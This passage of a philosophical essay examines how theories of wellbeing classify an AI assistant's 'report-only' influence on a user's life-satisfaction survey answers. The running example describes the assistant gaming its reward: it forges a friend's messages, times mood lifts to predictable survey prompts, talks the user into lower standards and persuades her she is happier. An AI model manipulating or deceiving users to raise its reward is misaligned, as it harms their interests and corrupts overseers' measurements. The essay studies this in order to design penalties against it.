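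Feldman, who raised the dilemma about people who never take stock of their lives, avoids these problems by treating the attitude as basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, he holds that pleasure is purely an attitude towards something's being the case, and feeling is not essential to it. He defends this view in *Pleasure and the Good Life*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sensory pleasures have no value of their own on his theory. A hot shower is good for you, on his theory, because you are pleased to be having those sensations.

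The two kinds of hedonist disagree about what happened when the assistant taught Ana to expect less. On the classical view, judging her life to be better benefits her only if the judgement feels good or leads to something else that feels good. She may get a warm feeling when she thinks about how things are going. More importantly, she may stop lying awake over the job she didn't get. But she may also lose the pleasure of daydreaming about jobs she hopes for. Her net gain could be large, zero or negative.

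On Feldman's view, being pleased with one's life is itself a pleasure. So if Ana has become pleased with her life, the change in her evaluation is part of a change in her wellbeing, even if it has no further effects. She also no longer has the displeasure of wishing she had the better job.

This brings Feldman closer to the life-satisfaction theorists, but his view still differs from theirs. You can judge that your life meets your standards without being pleased with it, just as you can judge that a wardrobe meets your requirements without taking any pleasure in it. Feldman's account of happiness also counts only the pleasure a person is taking in things at the time, so Ana's satisfaction with her life adds nothing while she is thinking about a recipe. Even when she is pleased with her whole life, a minute of that pleasure adds no more to her happiness than a minute of being equally pleased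 with her soup.

Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, objects that pleasure without any feel is implausible, and suggests that Feldman could keep most of his theory by allowing that taking pleasure in something has a feel of its own. The two versions would then imply nearly the same thing about Ana. On Feldman's theory as it stands, she would be better off if she were sincerely pleased with her life, even if her experience stayed just as flat. Mason seems right that this is hard to believe, at least if being better off is supposed to be a matter of pleasure.

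### When only the judgement changes

Under hedonism, whether a life-satisfaction report can be manipulated without changing wellbeing depends on how far people's judgements of their lives can vary independently of their feelings. Feldman thinks someone could judge her life to be going well without any accompanying pleasant feeling. Plant accepts this in theory, but says the judgement and the feeling seem inseparable in practice.

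Plant is plausibly right that most people who judge that their life is going well feel at least slightly pleased as they do so. But it doesn't follow that the rest of their time is pleasant. Heathwood describes a woman with a busy, high-powered career who judges that her life meets or exceeds her ideals, though day to day she is always some mixture of anxious, annoyed and exhausted. She may well feel satisfied whenever she takes stock of her life, but she doesn't do that very often.

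Suppose the assistant changed only Ana's judgement, so that she now thinks her life is an 8 but feels exactly as she would have otherwise. On the classical view, this influence is report-only, even though she answered honestly and read the scale as she always has. An unrestricted life-satisfaction theorist would say that she had gained 3 points of wellbeing. A confidential survey or a check for rescaling would not help settle the disagreement, because her answer accurately states her opinion.

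Heathwood suggests testing your own view of cases like this by asking which of two policies you would want for yourself. One improves people's days without making them rate their lives any higher, and the other raises their ratings without improving their days. Many people would presumably choose the better days, although someone who cares a great deal about living up to her ideals might hesitate.

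If Plant is right, every favourable judgement brings some pleasure, so the pure case never happens. That would be awkward for a strict definition of report-only influence, which requires wellbeing to stay exactly the same. If Ana felt satisfied for even half a minute while filling in the form, lowered expectations would count as changing her wellbeing, just as a mended friendship does. The mood lift shows how to avoid this.

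### One hour in 480

Assume that Ana's mood can be rated from 0 to 10, like her life satisfaction, and that she is awake for 16 hours a day, or 480 hours in a 30-day month. The assistant raises her mood by 3 points for one hour. Spread over the month, that comes to

3 × 1 ÷ 480 ≈ 0.006 points.

Her report rises by 3 points. If this is read as a measure of how her month felt, it overstates the improvement by a factor of 480. The factor grows with the period the report is taken to cover. It would be about 1,440 for the three months since the March survey, and there would be no overstatement if the survey had asked only about the past hour. The ONS question asks about life "nowadays", which sets no definite period, but nobody would take it to mean the last hour.

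Heathwood makes a similar point with an old experiment in which finding a dime on a photocopier raised people's reported life satisfaction. (The effects found in mood experiments of this kind have mostly shrunk in larger samples.) He thinks it quite plausible that the good mood adds "a tiny bit" to a person's happiness, which is all a hedonist has to claim. Someone who thinks happiness is satisfaction with one's whole life has to say that the dime made the finder's whole life a good deal happier.

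The hour did Ana some good, so by the strict definition it was not report-only. But that doesn't justify her 8. For a hedonist, the useful question is how much of the reported rise reflects better feelings, which is a matter of degree. The following figures, invented but realistic, illustrate how much this can vary. One point-hour is a mood one point higher for one hour.

| What the assistant did, with a 3-point rise in the report each time | Point-hours gained in the month | Rise in average mood | Factor by which the report overstates it |
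|---|---|---|---|
| Got her to enter 8 without meaning it | 0 | 0 | No gain to overstate |
| Cheered her up for one hour (3 points) | 3 | 0.006 | 480 |
| Lowered her standards, so that she feels 2 points better for the ten minutes a day when she thinks about her life | 10 | 0.02 | 144 |
| Lowered her standards as above, and so also ended an hour's brooding a day (2 points) | 70 | 0.15 | 21 |
| Cheered her up for an hour every day (3 points) | 90 | 0.19 | 16 |
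| Helped to mend the friendship, which ended an hour's brooding a day (2 points) and gave her four Sundays of four hours (2 points) | 92 | 0.19 | 16 |

Even the mended friendship raises her average mood by only a fifth of a point. This is not grounds for dismissing it, because life satisfaction and average mood are measured in different units, and there is no reason to expect a 3-point rise in one to come with a 3-point rise in the other. The last column is therefore better for comparing influences than for judging any one alone. If 0.19 is typical of a real improvement of this size, the single cheerful hour produces about a thirtieth of the gain that the report would lead one to expect.

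Changed standards have no fixed place in the ranking because the same change is worth seven times as much if it also stops the brooding. The survey answer doesn't show whether it has. A hedonist developer would object to lowering people's expectations only if their days felt the same afterwards.

More surprisingly, an hour of cheering up every day comes out about as good as the friendship. A strict hedonist has to accept this for the month in question, though she can add that the friendship will go on giving Ana pleasant Sundays without further work from the assistant. John Stuart Mill would have answered differently, because he held that the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination are worth more than those of mere sensation, even when they are equally intense and long. Giving the Sundays more weight would put the friendship ahead. But some philosophers think Mill abandoned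 hedonism with this view, and the weights would have to come from something other than how the hours feel.

The cheerful hour may not even add to Ana's wellbeing over the month. If its effect wore off and she then felt a point lower than usual for three hours after supper, the loss would exactly cancel the gain. The influence would then be strictly report-only, although it was pleasant while it lasted.

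Hedonists also think the source of a pleasure doesn't matter to wellbeing. Philosophers often cite the deceived businessman against them. If the assistant had forged the friend's messages and Ana never found out, a hedonist would have to count every pleasant hour the messages gave her in full toward her wellbeing. The forgery would therefore not be report-only, though it would be wrong for other reasons and risky for Ana.

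### Mistaking how one feels

All these figures depend on knowing what Ana's mood was, and Ana herself could be wrong about it. Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* that widespread and serious errors about our own feelings are a real possibility, because some moods greatly affect the quality of our experience even when we can't detect them. Results based on what people say about their feelings might then be systematically misleading.

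Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, goes further and thinks most people are poor judges even of their current experience. When his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes, he sincerely considers it and finds no anger. He is usually wrong, because she can tell more from his face than he can by introspection. He asks readers whether they really enjoy Christmas, or really feel bad while washing up, and suspects that few have checked. He also imagines neurosurgeons who could make you judge that you were experiencing red while suppressing the experience itself.

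If the same is possible for happiness, there is a way to raise Ana's score beyond the original five. Every few days the assistant remarks that she sounds much lighter than she did in spring, and she comes to believe it. In June she looks back on the past three months, now believes they were happy, and enters 8. She is honest, she reads the scale as before, she has not lowered her hopes, and nobody has cheered her up for the occasion. Only her belief about her happiness has changed, so on the classical view this is report-only, apart from whatever small pleasure she takes in the belief.

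How likely is this? Jäger (2009), in *Affective Ignorance*, gathers experimental evidence that people misjudge their emotions.

- In one study, people spent three hours in a simulated office. Those exposed to low-level noise showed more physiological and behavioural signs of stress than those in a quiet office, but they did not report feeling any more bothered, tense or unhappy. In an earlier study, less experienced office workers exposed to noise for a shorter time did report more stress, so Jäger suggests that the experienced ones had adapted to feeling bad.
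- Other studies picked out "repressors", people who report little anxiety but have an unrealistically good opinion of their own conduct. When researchers showed them distressing material, such as film of industrial accidents, their bodies reacted at least as strongly as other people's, but they reported little or no distress.
- Among 380 people in a community survey, those with more signs of alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's feelings, were also worse at recognising emotions in stories and photographs.

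These results support Jäger's claim about emotions better than they support the corresponding claim about pleasure. A racing heart is not itself unpleasant, so a hedonist could say that the office workers' bodies were under stress while their experience was fine. Jäger replies that repressors behave and react just as openly anxious people do, so anyone who denies that repressors are anxious must describe their state some other way. That is a fair demand when the question is whether they are anxious, but "aroused but not feeling it" is still a possible answer to how their afternoon felt. Jäger accepts that people with alexithymia may be aware of their experiences and fail only to match them with the right emotions.

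Everyday cases may be more persuasive. *The Experience and Meta-Awareness of Pleasure* compares having a feeling without noticing it to mind-wandering, where a reader has thoughts as she reads but only later realises she was having them. Haybron's example is a refrigerator with a whining bearing. The owner has long since stopped hearing it, but when it falls silent he realises how obnoxious it was and that it had been spoiling his time in the kitchen.

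Such cases are a problem for anyone who, like Feldman, explains pleasant and unpleasant sensations by the person's attitude to them. Ben Bramble argues that we can't dislike a sensation we are unaware of, so on these theories the whine could not have been unpleasant. Heathwood (2017), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, replies that the owner was weakly aware of it. He would not have said that he heard it, and might have denied it if asked, but he noticed when it stopped. Heathwood thinks this much awareness is enough for disliking something. If he is right, even an attitudinal hedonist can allow that people make mistakes about how pleasant their lives are.

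A week without the assistant would also be a rough test for Ana. If it had been making her days more pleasant in ways she couldn't describe, she should notice a difference. But she might notice one even if it hadn't, just as a smoker feels worse without cigarettes even if they never made his days better than a non-smoker's.

People are surely not wrong about all their experiences. Schwitzgebel admits that it would be difficult to mistake the redness of a bright red object in good light, and a bad toothache is presumably just as hard to miss. But most of Ana's 480 hours are mildly pleasant or mildly tiresome, and a confident assistant could most easily persuade her about how those hours felt.

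### Asking at the time

Memory also adds errors. When colonoscopies were still done without sedation, researchers asked patients to rate their pain throughout the procedure and to rate the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings depended heavily on how bad the pain was at its worst and at the end, while the length of the procedure made no difference. Heathwood reports that Diener and colleagues found the same pattern in people's assessments of entire lives. If Ana judges her three months this way, an assistant could raise her score with one memorable high point and a pleasant last day, which is close to what the mood lift did.

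Hedonists therefore prefer *experience sampling*, in which researchers prompt people at random times to rate how they feel at that moment, then average the ratings themselves. Ana doesn't have to remember anything, weigh her job against her friend, or have a standard for a good life. Suppose she gets five prompts a day, or 150 in the month. The chance that one of them falls in the cheerful hour is a little under a third, and if one does, it raises her average by 3 ÷ 150, or 0.02 points. On average, then, the hour adds 0.006 points to her score, which is what it was worth.

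The *day reconstruction method*, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, is less intrusive. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or having lunch with a colleague, and rate how they felt in each. Weighting the ratings by the length of each episode accounts for duration, which people neglect when they judge an experience as a whole. However, the method relies on people's memory of the day.

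Measures of feeling and of life satisfaction are related, but Eid and Diener and the Croatian researchers came to different conclusions about how closely. Even a correlation of 0.7, which would be high for questions of this sort, would leave about half the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. A strong correlation among people whom nobody is trying to influence would show that pleasant days and high satisfaction usually go together. That would be little reassurance, because an assistant rewarded for satisfaction would be looking for the exceptions, where people report high satisfaction without having pleasant days.

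Experience sampling can be influenced too. Ana could report a better mood than she has, or learn from the assistant that people enter 8 when they feel ordinary. If she has come to believe that she is happier, she may well report that each time, since the method still relies on her to say how she feels. Random timing protects the ratings only if the assistant can't predict the prompts. Suppose the prompts arrive through the same phone as the assistant, which cheers her up by 3 points for ten minutes around each one. All 150 ratings rise by 3, but her average mood over the month rises by only about 0.16, so the ratings overstate her gain by a factor of about 19.

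With day reconstruction, the assistant wouldn't need to know when the questions were coming. It could talk over each day with her at bedtime and dwell on the parts that went well. The next morning she would remember the lunch better than the commute, and rate the day as more pleasant than it was.

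## Desire theories and objective lists

Hedonists, and life-satisfaction theorists who add no conditions, hold that Ana is as well off with forged messages as with real ones, provided she never finds out. Most desire theorists and objective-list theorists disagree, because they think wellbeing depends partly on what happens outside a person's mind.

### Getting what you want and thinking you have it

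Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes desire theories as holding that the best thing for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. A desire is fulfilled when the thing the person wants happens, even if they don't feel satisfied or hear about it. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) says most desire theorists agree that the stronger a desire is, the more its fulfilment benefits the person and the more its frustration harms them.

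Desire theories also count only what people want for its own sake. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player in order to hear the Pixies. If the player comes on but stays silent, he has gained nothing. Ana may likewise want a message from her friend to appear on her phone, but only because she wants the friend back. The forgery gives her the message without the friend, so on the standard theory it is report-only. She presumably also wants pleasant evenings, and the messages give her some, so the gain isn't quite zero. Desire theorists can say the same about the deceived businessman. He wanted a faithful wife and didn't have one, and it doesn't matter what he would have said if he had found out.

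The standard theory has odder results when people edit their answers. Ana entered 8 because she didn't want to make trouble for the assistant. If she wants the assistant to do well for its own sake, and her 8 helps, the theory implies that misreporting how her life was going made her life go better. In a similar case from Parfit, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feel sorry for him, and strongly want him to recover. He does recover, but you never meet again. On the standard theory, his recovery makes your life go better, which is hard to believe.

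Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life, though he admits it may be unclear which desires that leaves out. Heathwood thinks this restriction leaves out too much. He badly wanted Tiger Woods to win the Masters in 2019, and he thinks the win was good for him as well as for Woods. He would instead exclude cases in which the person doesn't know she got what she wanted. That excludes the stranger's case, and Ana's 8 if she never hears what became of it. But if the assistant sent her a thank-you message, her 8 would become a small benefit to her.

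A theorist who requires awareness must still decide whether the desired thing has to happen. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the view that a person benefits from a satisfied desire only while she is aware that it is satisfied. Heathwood drops the requirement that the thing happen. In his *subjective desire satisfactionism*, a person benefits when she wants something for its own sake and believes, at the same time, that it is so. The benefit equals the strength of the desire. Wanting something just as strongly while believing that it isn't so is equally bad for her, and the value of a life is the total. The three versions give different sets of verdicts on Ana's wish for her friend's forgiveness.

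| | Standard theory | With awareness required | Heathwood's subjective theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend has forgiven her and she knows | Better off | Better off | Better off |
| The assistant forged his forgiveness | No gain | No gain | Better off |
| He has forgiven her but hasn't told her | Better off | No gain | No gain |

So on Heathwood's theory, the forgery benefits Ana as much as real forgiveness would, for as long as she believes in it. On the standard theory, the forgery is a report-only influence. The bottom row shows the reverse case, in which Ana's wellbeing rises on the standard theory while her score stays at 5.

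Heathwood also accepts that someone who has always wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday is better off in the years beforehand if he believes he will get it. By the same reasoning, the assistant would benefit Ana by telling her every morning that the job she hoped for was still within reach. Once she learned that it wasn't, she would be worse off for as long as she still wanted it. Whether months of false hope outweigh a few weeks of disappointment depends on whether duration counts, which desire theorists dispute.

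These verdicts resemble a hedonist's because, for Heathwood, being pleased that something is so consists in wanting it to be so and believing that it is. He argues that the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same theory. He is less sure about the businessman, whose life lacked respect, love and achievement. Heathwood agrees that something was wrong with that life but doubts that the man was worse off.

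### Changing the desires to fit the life

Instead of deceiving Ana about whether she has what she wants, the assistant can change what she wants. Suppose that in March she has a good flat, good health and a sister she is close to, and that her desires for these things have a combined strength of 15. She also wants the better job (strength 6) and her friend back (strength 4), but has neither. (The units are invented and unrelated to the survey's scale.) On a *summative* desire theory, which adds up all her desires and counts the unsatisfied ones as negative, her total is 15 − 6 − 4 = 5.

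If three months of conversation remove Ana's two frustrated desires, her total rises to 15. If she got the job and the friend instead, it would rise to 25. So on this theory, giving up a frustrated desire adds exactly half as much wellbeing as fulfilling it. Changing her standards therefore changes her wellbeing as well as her report, but a developer who adopted the theory would still have a reason to prefer helping her with the letter.

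Parfit's addiction case is a well-known problem for the summative theory. He imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful unless it goes unfulfilled for an hour, when it becomes very painful, but he gives you ample supplies. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now. If the desire has a strength of 8, the summative theory implies that you are 240 points better off after 30 days, yet hardly anyone would accept the drug on those terms.

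An assistant could produce something similar without a drug. Ana might come to want, every morning, to tell it how she slept. She doesn't enjoy telling it, but it would bother her if she couldn't. The assistant is always available, so each morning adds another fulfilled desire to her total.

Parfit's solution is to count only *global* desires, which are about one's life as a whole, or some part of it considered as a whole. When the addict thinks about his life, he would rather not be an addict, so the addiction makes his life worse. Ana might similarly prefer not to be someone who has to check in with a chatbot before breakfast.

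But changed standards alter these global desires. Wanting a certain career is a desire about a large part of one's life, considered as a whole. Once Ana stops wanting that career, her life fits her remaining global desires, and a global theorist has to say that she is better off. The global theory therefore avoids counting a new, satisfied craving as a gain in wellbeing, but it still counts the loss of an ambition as one.

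The global theory also doesn't cover anyone who has no desires about their life as a whole. Richard Kraut points out that it is good for a baby to start learning a language, although she doesn't want to. Heathwood replies that this is a problem only for the global theory. On the summative theory, learning to talk is good for the baby because she will be able to fulfil many more of her desires later.

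An *informed-desire* theorist counts what people would want if they knew all the facts. In Heathwood's example, a thirsty hiker named Audie badly wants to drink from a stream, not knowing that parasites in it will make her ill for weeks. She wouldn't want to drink if she knew. Now suppose the assistant put Ana off the job by telling her only about people who got one like it and regretted it. If a fully informed Ana would want the job, it still counts, and she is no better off for having stopped wanting it. If a fully informed Ana wouldn't want it, then it didn't count in March either, and her 5 was too low. In both cases, her wellbeing was the same in March and June, so the influence was report-only.

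However, this holds only if the assistant changed her beliefs. If it changed her basic tastes, so that she would now prefer a quiet life however much she knew, her informed desires have changed too. Heathwood thinks a fully informed person can coherently come to want different things for their own sake.

Heathwood also thinks the appeal to full information is a mistake. If he knew everything, he might love sea urchin, James Joyce and opera, but as he is now, he would dislike all three, and making him sit through an opera would do him no good. A desire theory could instead count what his informed self would want for his actual self, but the informed self might despise him and wish him ill. If we stipulate that the informed self wants what is good for him, we are using the idea the theory is supposed to explain.

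In his view, the simple theory can handle Audie's case by itself. Quenching her thirst was good for her, but the weeks of illness made it bad for her overall. The same could be said of an assistant that tells Ana she was right about the quarrel. She wanted to hear it, so hearing it benefits her. If she then doesn't write the letter, it may harm her much more than it helped, but a survey that evening would record only the benefit.

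### Is the life-satisfaction theory a desire theory?

Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the life-satisfaction theory is really the global desire theory under another name.

1. On the global desire theory, a person's wellbeing consists in fulfilling her desires about how her life goes overall.
2. On the life-satisfaction theory, it consists in her evaluation of how her life is going overall.
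3. The only way for her to evaluate her life overall is to compare how it is going with how she desires it to go.
4. So both theories make the same comparison decisive, and both let her decide what makes her life go well.

Roughly speaking, Haybron says, satisfying a desire involves actually getting what you want, whereas life satisfaction involves thinking that you are getting it. If you wanted there to be cheese on the moon and somebody put some there without telling you, your desire would be fulfilled, but you would be no more satisfied with your life.

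Plant replies that each theory comes in both forms. Heathwood's desire theory requires only that people think they are getting what they want, while Sumner's life-satisfaction theory excludes satisfaction that depends on misinformation. This seems right, but then calling the two theories the same doesn't settle the case of the forged messages. We still have to decide whether Ana must have her friend back to be better off, or only believe that she does.

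One could also separate the theories by treating an evaluation as a judgement and a desire as a kind of wanting. Plant answers that global desires involve both, because to find out what we truly want from life, we have to look at our urges and judge whether acting on them would make our lives better.

The third step is more doubtful. A mother might want, above everything else, to spend her life caring for a severely ill son. She does so and would choose it again, but she would say her own life was going badly. Her strongest global desire has come true, yet her evaluation of her life is low. Plant could say that only desires about what is good for her should count. But applying that restriction requires knowing what she thinks is good for her, which is the evaluation itself. Still, the theories are at least very close, and most people's evaluations probably follow their global desires.

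If Plant is right, a global desire theorist also faces the objection that people could change their wellbeing at whim. Plant notes that anyone who accepts such a theory should be excited by encouraging people to judge their lives as going maximally well, instead of finding ways to make them richer. An assistant that lowered Ana's expectations would be doing a modest version of this.

### Old desires or new

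When someone's desires change, a desire theorist has to decide which desires to use in comparing her life before and after. Ana's job and friendships were the same in June as in March, but she rated them 5 in March and, with her new standards, 8 in June.

| | By her March desires | By her June desires |
|---|---|---|
| Her life in March | 5 | 8 |
| Her life in June | 5 | 8 |

If we judge both months by the same desires, she has gained nothing, whichever desires we choose. She gains 3 points only if we judge March by her March desires and June by her June ones. Whether a change in standards affects only the report therefore depends on whether we may judge a person's wellbeing by different desires at different times.

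Ana's opinion in June doesn't settle this. According to Plant, one attraction of letting people decide what makes their lives go well is that they can revise their view of the past. His example is a reformed hedonist who was very satisfied with his hard-partying student years but now thinks his life was going badly then. If we let Ana do the same, she may say that her life was already an 8 in March and she was too ambitious to see it. Taking her word for it would mean the assistant hadn't made her any better off.

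Heathwood argues that a desire counts toward wellbeing only while the person has it, so the standard for judging her life changes when her desires do. Suppose you wanted rock and roll on your fiftieth birthday for most of your life, but a week beforehand you come to prefer easy listening. It would be perverse to play you rock and roll because you had wanted it for all those years. Old desires matter as evidence of what a person may want now or later, but fulfilling them after they have gone does nothing for her. On this view, Ana's 8 in June is as accurate as her 5 was in March, and her wellbeing has risen.

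The birthday case is persuasive partly because nobody engineered the change and very little depends on it. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers a harder one. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that if you do, you will prefer being single, and that if you don't, you will prefer being married. Your preferences therefore can't tell you which life is better for you. Bykvist thinks the problem is worse still, because we may contradict ourselves if we use preferences to decide which of two lives is better for someone and desires to decide how good each one is. Suppose you would get a fair amount of what you want if married, and rather less if single. Marriage is then better for you judged by your desires, but worse judged by the preference you would have if married.

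In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) argues that a life should be judged by how you feel about it when you are leading it, not by how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. So to choose between two futures that would give you different preferences, you should ask how good each would be for the person you would become.

Ana in March would have hated to lose her ambition, but on this view her dislike counts against that future only through any distress it causes her at the time. The assistant should therefore prefer the future in which she expects less and rates her life at 8 to the one in which she still rates it at 5. That seems reasonable when someone is deciding whether to marry. It is much less attractive when somebody else decides for them, because the more thoroughly an assistant changes its users' attitudes, the better it will seem to have treated them.

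*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a different approach, *preference-affecting* views, on which it is good to give people what they want but neutral to give them new wants that their lives already satisfy. These views parallel the view that we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people. According to the post, changing someone's attitudes to fit her life would be worse for her on such views. Ana wanted a job and a friend. She has neither, and on these views the contentment that replaced those desires doesn't make up for the lack.

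One could also compromise by giving some weight to both the March and the June desires. A change in Ana's standards alone would still leave her wellbeing the same, since any fixed weighting gives the same life the same score in both months. The compromise matters when something else changes, such as someone now offering Ana the job. Taking it would raise her life from 5 to 9 by her March desires but leave it at 8 by her June desires. With equal weights, the job would raise her wellbeing by 2 points, and an assistant that cared about her wellbeing would at least mention the offer.

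### What is on the list

Objective-list theorists avoid the question of which desires matter, since the goods on their lists contribute to wellbeing whether or not anyone wants them. James Griffin's list contains accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Martha Nussbaum's is longer and includes life, health, bodily integrity, emotional attachment, practical reason and play. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

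If neither pleasure nor satisfaction is on the list, changing Ana's standards is report-only influence, and so is almost everything else the assistant could do to her mood or opinions. This is the largest class of report-only influence under any of the four theories. Even an hour of good cheer every evening for a year would not improve her wellbeing unless it helped her to be, say, healthier or a better friend. That seems too strict, and it is a good reason to put enjoyment on the list, as Griffin does.

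When enjoyment or satisfaction is one of several items on an objective list, changing it changes wellbeing a little. Suppose the list contains relationships and accomplishment, each weighted 0.3, and autonomy and satisfaction, each weighted 0.2. Ana's amount of each item can range from 0 to 10, and her survey answer is 8 in every row except the first.

| | Relationships | Accomplishment | Autonomy | Satisfaction | Wellbeing |
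|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.0 |
| June, standards changed openly | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5.6 |
| June, standards changed covertly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| June, friendship mended | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

When the assistant openly persuades her to expect less, her answer rises by 3 points and her wellbeing by 0.6. Mending the friendship raises her wellbeing by 1.5. If the assistant covertly changes her standards and this lowers her autonomy by 4 points, her answer rises but her wellbeing falls. A penalty for influence that changes only her answer would miss this case, because her wellbeing changes too.

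The weights are invented, and some philosophers doubt that real ones exist. It isn't clear how much autonomy a given amount of friendship is worth, or what such a comparison would mean. Heathwood points out that some comparisons are easy. If pleasure and understanding are both good for us, then understanding quantum mechanics for the rest of your life is worth more than one lick of a lollipop. So the goods can be compared in principle, and when we can't compare two amounts of them, there may be an answer we don't know. But a developer would need that answer, because the covert change would look much worse with a weight of 0.4 on autonomy than with 0.2.

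People also ask why a list should contain these items and not others. Heathwood thinks the objective-list theorist can reply that this is a basic fact about value, much as the hedonist has to say about pleasure.

Heathwood's main objection to objective lists is that people may not care about the items on them. In one of his examples, Ira is a happy autistic man who gets no pleasure from company and prefers to hike, follow baseball and listen to music alone. He kept up friendships through his twenties because people had told him to, but the friendships never gave him anything he wanted. Heathwood thinks they did Ira no good. He accepts the *resonance constraint*, which says that nothing is good in itself for a person unless she has a positive attitude towards it or it involves her having a positive attitude towards something.

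### Goods that need endorsement

Hybrid theories combine a list with something like the resonance constraint. A good on the list benefits you only if you want, enjoy or endorse it, and endorsing something that isn't good doesn't benefit you. In a simple version, the benefit is the amount of the good multiplied by how fully you endorse it, from 0 to 1, so Ira's friendships don't benefit him because his endorsement of them is 0.

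A change in standards can then improve wellbeing itself. Suppose Ana's present job would be worth 6 to her if she fully endorsed it. In March she keeps comparing it with the job she didn't get, so she only half endorses it, and it is worth 3. If the assistant helps her see that the work is useful and that she is good at it, she comes to endorse it fully and it is worth 6, though the job hasn't changed.

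The lost friendship, by contrast, is worth 0 however she feels about it, because there is no friendship to endorse. If her score rose because she stopped minding about the friend, the influence was report-only. The same is true of the forged messages, because the friendship she endorses doesn't exist. To classify a change in standards, then, a hybrid theorist would have to know which parts of Ana's life she has become content with, and whether those parts are good. Her score doesn't show either.

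### Adaptive preferences

Many people accept objective lists because of *adaptive preferences*, which people form by fitting their wants to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster popularized the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen describes a beggar and a housewife who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He thinks the problem affects desire theories as well as happiness theories, because people without hope "lack the courage to desire much". If wellbeing consists in fulfilling your desires, people who have learned to want very little seem to have lost very little by being poor.

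Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we need a standard that doesn't depend on what people have learned to want. A woman who never gets enough to eat lacks health and bodily security, whether or not she complains. Sumner, whose theory is subjective, considers this the main reason to doubt such theories.

Heathwood offers subjectivists several replies.

- Some goods on Nussbaum's list help people even if they don't care about them. Anyone who lives longer has more time to get what she wants.
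- Hardly anyone can become completely untroubled by hunger or homelessness. A beggar who finds steady work will nearly always be better off by his own lights, even if he had adapted fairly well to begging.
- If people in desperate circumstances want very little, they also get very little by having it. Someone who wanted more and got it would be better off.

The last reply needs a summative theory. In the earlier calculation, giving up a frustrated desire took Ana from 5 towards 15, while fulfilling it took her towards 25, so on that theory people who stop wanting something do worse than if they had got it. But if wellbeing depends on the proportion of your desires that you fulfil, someone who has one easy desire and fulfils it does as well as anyone can.

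Heathwood's point about hunger is strong for the people Sen has in mind, but much weaker for Ana. She has a decent job, enough to eat and a sister to talk to, and someone in her position really can stop minding that a career didn't happen. So subjectivists can answer the argument more easily when people are badly deprived than when they have comfortably settled for less.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to the way people use the idea of adaptive preferences against disabled people. Many disabled people say that their lives are going well and that they don't wish to be otherwise. If others reply that they have only adapted, complaints count as evidence that disability is bad, but contentment never counts as evidence that it isn't. Barnes argues that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. Everyone adapts to their circumstances. Few of us are upset that we can't fly, and nobody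 thinks our judgment about this is distorted. We call an adaptation a distortion only when we already think the person is missing something important.

There is some evidence that such contentment reflects more than how people answer surveys, since Lacey and colleagues found that people with lung disease or diabetes were not just interpreting the scale differently. This finding doesn't rule out that their standards changed, but Barnes argues that a change in standards doesn't prove error.

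A defender of Sen can accept much of this. He can say that the argument was never meant to show that hunger is bad. We know that on other grounds, and adaptation explains why some hungry people don't say so. This is a good reply about hunger. For disability, the critic has to show, without appealing to adaptation, that being disabled makes people worse off apart from the effects of stairs, prejudice and low incomes. He should also distinguish between becoming disabled, which may be a painful upheaval, and being disabled, which may not be bad at all.

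Another reply is to judge a preference by how it came about rather than by what it is for. The fox would eat the grapes if the branch dropped, so his opinion of them depends on their being out of reach. One could ask whether people would also go back to their old preference if the option returned. Some disabled people say they would refuse a cure, which is evidence that they aren't in the fox's position. Others would accept one, but that doesn't show they are badly off now, any more than accepting a pay rise shows that someone was poor.

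Barnes's objection also applies to Ana. If she says in June that she is content with her job, it isn't enough to reply that she used to want a better one. But even someone who thinks her job is fine can point out that the assistant had a stake in her answer and spent three months encouraging it, which is a reason to check. Suppose a vacancy for the job she once hoped for comes up in July. If she applies the same evening, the assistant had only persuaded her that a job she couldn't get wasn't worth having. If she reads the advert with interest and decides to stay where she is, anyone who still thinks she is worse off than she believes will have to name something she lacks besides a job she doesn't want.

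## What an AI designer must assume to penalise report-only influence

Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant wants to train it on survey answers without rewarding it for higher answers that do users no good. It could reward the rise in Ana's report and subtract a penalty for the part of the rise that her wellbeing doesn't match:

penalty = rise in report − rise in wellbeing

Both terms compare Ana in June with how she would have been in June without the assistant. The assistant raised her report by 3 points. If it also raised her wellbeing by 3, the penalty is 0. If it left her wellbeing unchanged, the penalty is 3, and if it lowered her wellbeing by 1, the penalty is 4.

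A company that subtracts the whole penalty from the rise in the report is left with the rise in wellbeing. If it could calculate the penalty exactly, it would already know how much better off Ana was and wouldn't need the survey. In practice, a designer has to estimate the penalty by recognising some kinds of influence and judging how much good each one does. To do that, she has to make six assumptions.

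1. Ana has an evaluation of her life apart from the number she gives.
2. The designer has a theory of which facts about Ana make up her wellbeing.
3. Reports and wellbeing share a unit.
4. There is a baseline, meaning a definite answer to the question of what influence Ana would otherwise have met.
5. There is a standard for separating acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing her evaluation.
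6. There is evidence besides the report, and training the assistant doesn't corrupt it.

### Something for the report to be wrong about

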